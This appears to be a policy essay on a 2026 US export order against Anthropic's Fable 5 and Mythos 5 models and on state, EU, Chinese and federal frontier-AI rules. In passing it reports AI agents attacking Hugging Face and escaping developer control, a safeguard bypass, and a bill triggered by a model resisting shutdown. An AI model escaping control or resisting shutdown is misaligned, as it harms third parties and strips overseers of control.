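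The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of the flaw, though much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. Whether the flaw justified the order depends on what a government should try to prevent. A government could restrict a model only if it lets attackers do something they can't already do with other models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls this the incremental-risk approach, and Anthropic's defence relies on it. Or the government could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever other models can do. That is easier to administer and avoids waiting until the ability has spread, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer takes both approaches seriously, but objects that officials were choosing between them implicitly, case by case.

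The incremental approach seems better for a hosted model, because the government can still act if someone finds a worse flaw. Anthropic is drafting a severity score for such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much a flaw adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker has to do, and how easily other people could learn the technique. But a developer that scored its own model's flaws would have a reason to score them low and keep selling, so someone else would have to check the scores.

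There may have been another reason for the order. Some reports mentioned a worry that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer notes that this came from a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised it. US officials were also concerned about Glasswing partners with links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). If links to China were the main worry, a better classifier for Fable wouldn't have helped. Unless officials told Anthropic what it had to fix, it could only guess.

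### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then held intense daily talks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Glasswing partners abroad had to keep waiting, even if they needed to search the same software for the same security flaws as an American company on the list.

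On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stops the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can bring the requirement back if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry that the government could turn off its models (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models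 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

### A letter to one company

Kessler's bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), normally controls exports by publishing rules and lists that apply to everybody. It can also privately notify one company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters typically concern particular buyers, and public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

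Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers that Lutnick's letter relied on. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence for an export that might end up with foreign military intelligence. It applies only to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. The other power, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

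On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that act's requirements for public notice and consultation with other agencies. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would decide. Kessler later told Congress that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

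### Is answering a prompt an export?

Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a French student in Boston use Fable 5 to correct an essay, as if it were sending the model to France. It needed no licence for an American classmate, or for a French one with permanent residence.

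This is hard to reconcile with what BIS had said before. The student gets an answer but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

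The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so giving them access almost amounts to giving them the model. *Harvard Law Review* responds that the rules don't treat showing someone the object code of ordinary software as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers a better argument for the government. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped a foreigner build a controlled hacking tool might be an export. But this would justify requiring a licence only for answers like that, and not for help with an essay. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about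 whether they could. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear.

No court has settled whether the order went beyond the department's powers. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it did. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

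### The rule that Washington had dropped

The Biden administration's short-lived export rule of January 2025 covered model weights, not the use of a hosted service.

| | Rule of January 2025 | Letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models | Giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| Who had to comply | Any developer with such a model | Anthropic |
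| How the government announced it | In the Federal Register | In a private letter |
| Time before it applied | About four months | None |
| What happened to it | The government dropped it before companies had to comply | The government lifted it after 18 days |

Under the 2025 rule, foreign customers could have kept using Fable, because its weights would have stayed with Anthropic. The rule fitted export law better than the letter did, since weights are a file that a company can send abroad. But it would not have stopped a foreign customer from using a hosted model to plan an attack.

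The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the department stopped an American company from selling its best product. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, thought Biden's proposals were flawed and too complex but at least predictable, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

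### Fast, but without an appeal

An agency that had to publish its evidence and hear objections first could not have got Fable offline that Friday night. If someone had found a way to unlock everything Mythos can do, waiting even a few days might have been dangerous. A law on hosted models should therefore include an emergency power, but such powers usually have limits. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", whereas a temporary order that an American federal judge issues without hearing the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

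The letter that lifted the controls doesn't promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department reimposes them, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic could have sued, but losing sales might have hurt it more than winning the case would have helped. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) suggests that other companies in this position may also do better to negotiate than to sue.

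Without a published standard, it's also hard to tell whether the government treated Anthropic fairly. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners in late June, so its concern extended beyond Anthropic.

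President Trump's executive order of 2 June had kept government review voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that process. A company can still refuse a review, but it then risks losing its foreign customers overnight. One person familiar with the matter described this to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to replace it with a statute, which a later Senate draft would begin to do.

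### Checking hundreds of millions of customers

Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic could still serve an American criminal, but not a Canadian using Fable to protect a hospital. Nationality is also hard to check, especially when other companies build a model into their own products and the developer never deals with the users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace every tool that sent requests to the two models and find out which foreign employees or contractors could use each tool.

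Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people would create a valuable target for thieves and would not show what those people intend. Vetting the few hundred organisations that want a model with fewer safeguards could cover more useful questions, such as which systems an applicant defends and which of its employees would have access.

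*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) warns that such arrangements let companies decide who gets access, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's. A developer earns more from each organisation it admits, so it has a reason to accept doubtful applicants. It may also know less than the government about an applicant's links to foreign intelligence services. An authority could check those links without choosing all the customers itself.

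## What do current laws and bills control?

The Commerce Department turned to export law in June because no federal statute covered the release of a dangerous model. In *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, Representative Lori Trahan complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. Three states, the European Union and China have passed their own rules, and members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

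Some of these measures sound like licensing but aren't. If officials do nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one that faces only a veto can release its model.

### Disclosure: California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, and must tell the state about serious incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights. These larger developers must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

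The law sets no minimum level of safety for models. A large developer has to follow its own framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that promised very little could therefore comply easily. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that later policies can use.

Some of that evidence will be missing, because the law defines incidents narrowly. According to the text AGORA reproduces, a developer must report stolen weights or loss of control of a model only if death or injury results. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls,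 in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 went further, forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's financial regulator received broad power to write detailed rules, so New York could still become stricter than California.

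Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers |
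| Main duties | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents | Much the same | Much the same, plus a yearly audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The dates and penalties for Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, although Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets safety staff sue an employer that punishes them for reporting a danger. A $1 million fine would do little to deter a developer that would lose $200 million by delaying a launch for four weeks, as in the earlier example. The developer may worry more about customers and investors learning that it broke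 its own safety rules.

### Supply: Europe and China

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Every provider must document its model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data, though providers of open-weight models can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements. A provider whose model exceeds the act's threshold of 10^25 training operations must generally also reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attackers and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

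None of these rules requires permission to release a model, but Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission what amounts to a veto. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which is more likely to deter it than California's penalty.

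China's rules come closest to a licensing system. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, officials test the service, and the company can't launch it until they accept the filing. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. It can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

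These tests mainly concern what a chatbot says. A technical standard published in 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and most of the risks it lists involve political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. A model could pass while being very good at finding security holes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) finds that China requires assessments before deployment and reports of incidents, but has done much less to reduce catastrophic risks during research and development. The filing rules don't apply to a company that builds or uses a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

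### Testing before release

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 made government review of frontier models voluntary, so there is no formal penalty for declining. In late July the White House was close to finishing the detailed framework, but it was still unclear how the review would work, which models counted as frontier and whether the framework was really voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

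A bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to testing by the Department of Energy. They would have to give the department whatever it needed, including the model's weights. A developer that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill, which Congress has not passed, would forbid developers from releasing a model without testing, but it wouldn't let the department refuse a model that does badly. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had just helped testers design a weapon. The bill would create neither a licence nor a veto, but it would require the department to propose to Congress a permanent system of oversight that could include either.

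### The power to stop a model

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December.

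The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the company.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit |
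| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

Theft of model weights and loss of control would count as serious incidents even if nobody was hurt, which would close the gap in California's law. For most of these duties, each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million for every day it continued.

The bill would bar large developers from building, releasing or running a frontier model without registering. Registration would differ from a licence because developers would only have to state who owns the company and whom to contact, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a correctly completed form because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not registering would be only $10,000 a day.

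The bill does license the organisations that assess very large developers. An organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and report at least every six months. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives an assessor a reason to be strict, which Boeing's employees lacked when they approved work on the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out that large developers below the "very large" category would face the lighter audit, which checks only whether they followed their own framework.

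Section 8 contains the veto, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or by giving help with a weapon "that is not publicly available". Because of that wording, the flaw in Fable 5 would probably not have justified an order by itself, since several weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had made it do.

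The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the developer if there was no time. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would need written findings, would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for ten years.

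Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the order lapse after 45 days, the developer would never get a judge to decide whether it had been justified. A developer whose model would have earned $1 billion evenly over 20 weeks would by then have lost about $320 million. The bill stops the Secretary from issuing another provisional order on the same facts, but a developer should still be able to ask a court for a ruling afterwards, since that wouldn't slow the government down in an emergency.

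The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for the government to restrict a frontier developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems designed to prevent another letter like the one to Anthropic. But officials could still try to use export law by giving a different reason, such as stopping a foreign army from getting the technology.

A rival bill introduced on the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after something had gone wrong, such as a model resisting a shutdown order or unintentionally killing ten people. The bill would require developers to be technically able to shut their models down, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly require. Ignoring an order would cost a developer $20 million a day.

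Less is known about the Senate draft that Reuters reported in September. Stan writes that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the negotiations, and that a company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. How much power the government would have, and who would run the safety tests, were still in dispute. The senators had not published the text.

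### What would be left for the states?

The House bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have limited state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. State attorneys general could still have sued companies, but the federal government could have frozen those cases by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

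The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on how developers disclose catastrophic risks, report incidents or undergo audits, and the bar has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

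The limit on audits also covers any state requirement that a developer get "certification" or "other approval" before releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore stop California from creating a licence, but it would not create a federal one. Giving up state licences is reasonable if the federal veto works, because fifty licensing systems would be very difficult for developers to deal with. But if the Commerce Department never used its power, the states could do little about it.

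According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones.

### Anthropic's three proposals

Anthropic has argued for a stronger federal role, though it has changed its position on what power the government should have. The framework it published with Amodei's June essay would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These companies would have to test their models, hire independent evaluators and protect the model weights. The government could block or deter the release of a model with a significant risk of causing a catastrophe, and fines would rise with a company's global revenue. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was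 at least this strong.

In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to legislators. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the risk would now have to be "foreseeable" and "imminent", with the House bill's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion unchanged. Independent evaluators would tell the Commerce Department about such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, and the department would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Other agencies could not suspend a model.

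Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and proposed five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can take over the work of improving AI, and control of the overall pace of frontier development. The last two would apply before a developer had a model to sell. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

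Axios reported in December that White House adviser David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Critics of the October draft complained that it let a technology company decide how many deaths were acceptable.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but Sacks's charge doesn't fit the proposals very well. The June framework would cover Anthropic itself and exempt start-ups below its thresholds. A compulsory wait would hurt the company with the strongest model most, since that model would be the most useful for building the next one. Open-weight developers have more reason to worry, because they can't promise to withdraw a model later, which would make any safety standard harder for them to meet.

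Anthropic's interest is easier to see in the October draft. Four months after a letter shut down its best product, the company proposed that officials should have to persuade a judge before ordering a shutdown. That would have helped Anthropic in June, and it would help every other developer too. It's a sensible safeguard when there is time for a court hearing, but the House bill handles emergencies better because the Secretary can act the same day.

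### A real licence

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people, proposed a licensing system in *A Narrow Path* (2024). A developer would need a licence before training a model above a certain size, and another before adding major abilities to a model or putting it to a significantly new use. Training couldn't start until the regulator approved it. Large data centres would also need licences, so that the regulator could find out who was training which models.

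This would catch dangers that arise during training, such as the escapes by OpenAI's agents in May and June. But the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and an understaffed office could stop all progress by failing to respond. ControlAI would accept a long delay because it wants to postpone superintelligence for 20 years. People who think the risks are smaller, or the benefits more urgent, would prefer a veto.

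| Measure | If officials do nothing | Kind of control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | The public service can't launch | Licence, mainly for content | In force |
| EU AI Act | The model can stay on sale | Veto | In force |
| White House framework | The developer can release | Voluntary review | In operation, without a published final version |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The developer can release if it has cooperated | Compulsory testing | Not passed |
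| FRONTIER Act | The developer can release | Veto | Not passed |
| Senate draft | The developer can release, as far as reports show | Veto | No published text |
| Anthropic's October draft | The developer can release | Veto, through a court | Not introduced |
| ControlAI's plan | Training can't begin | Licence | Proposal only |

### What about everyone else who has a copy?

Hardly any of these measures affect possession by people other than developers. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to modified versions of a banned model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If the developer had already published the weights, it would have to stop distributing them, but unconnected people who had downloaded them could keep running them. The EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.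 Britain's ban on models made to produce child abuse images is a rare exception.

Part of the reason is that a law against merely possessing a model file would face the problems of enforcement, fairness and free speech discussed earlier. Such a law was also less necessary until recently, because the most dangerous models were closed.

Bills probably also focus on developers partly because legislators reuse the text of earlier laws. California wrote SB 53 to make large developers disclose risks, and the House bill copies most of its definitions almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The House bill adds a power to stop models but still places nearly every duty on the developer. There is no similarly well-known text for holders of model weights, and developers have little reason to write one.

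Those reasons don't explain why the bills also place so few requirements on companies that legally hold a closed model's weights. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require large developers to describe how they protect unpublished weights, but neither directly requires the cloud companies that only store the weights to secure them, even though these companies are few and easy to inspect.
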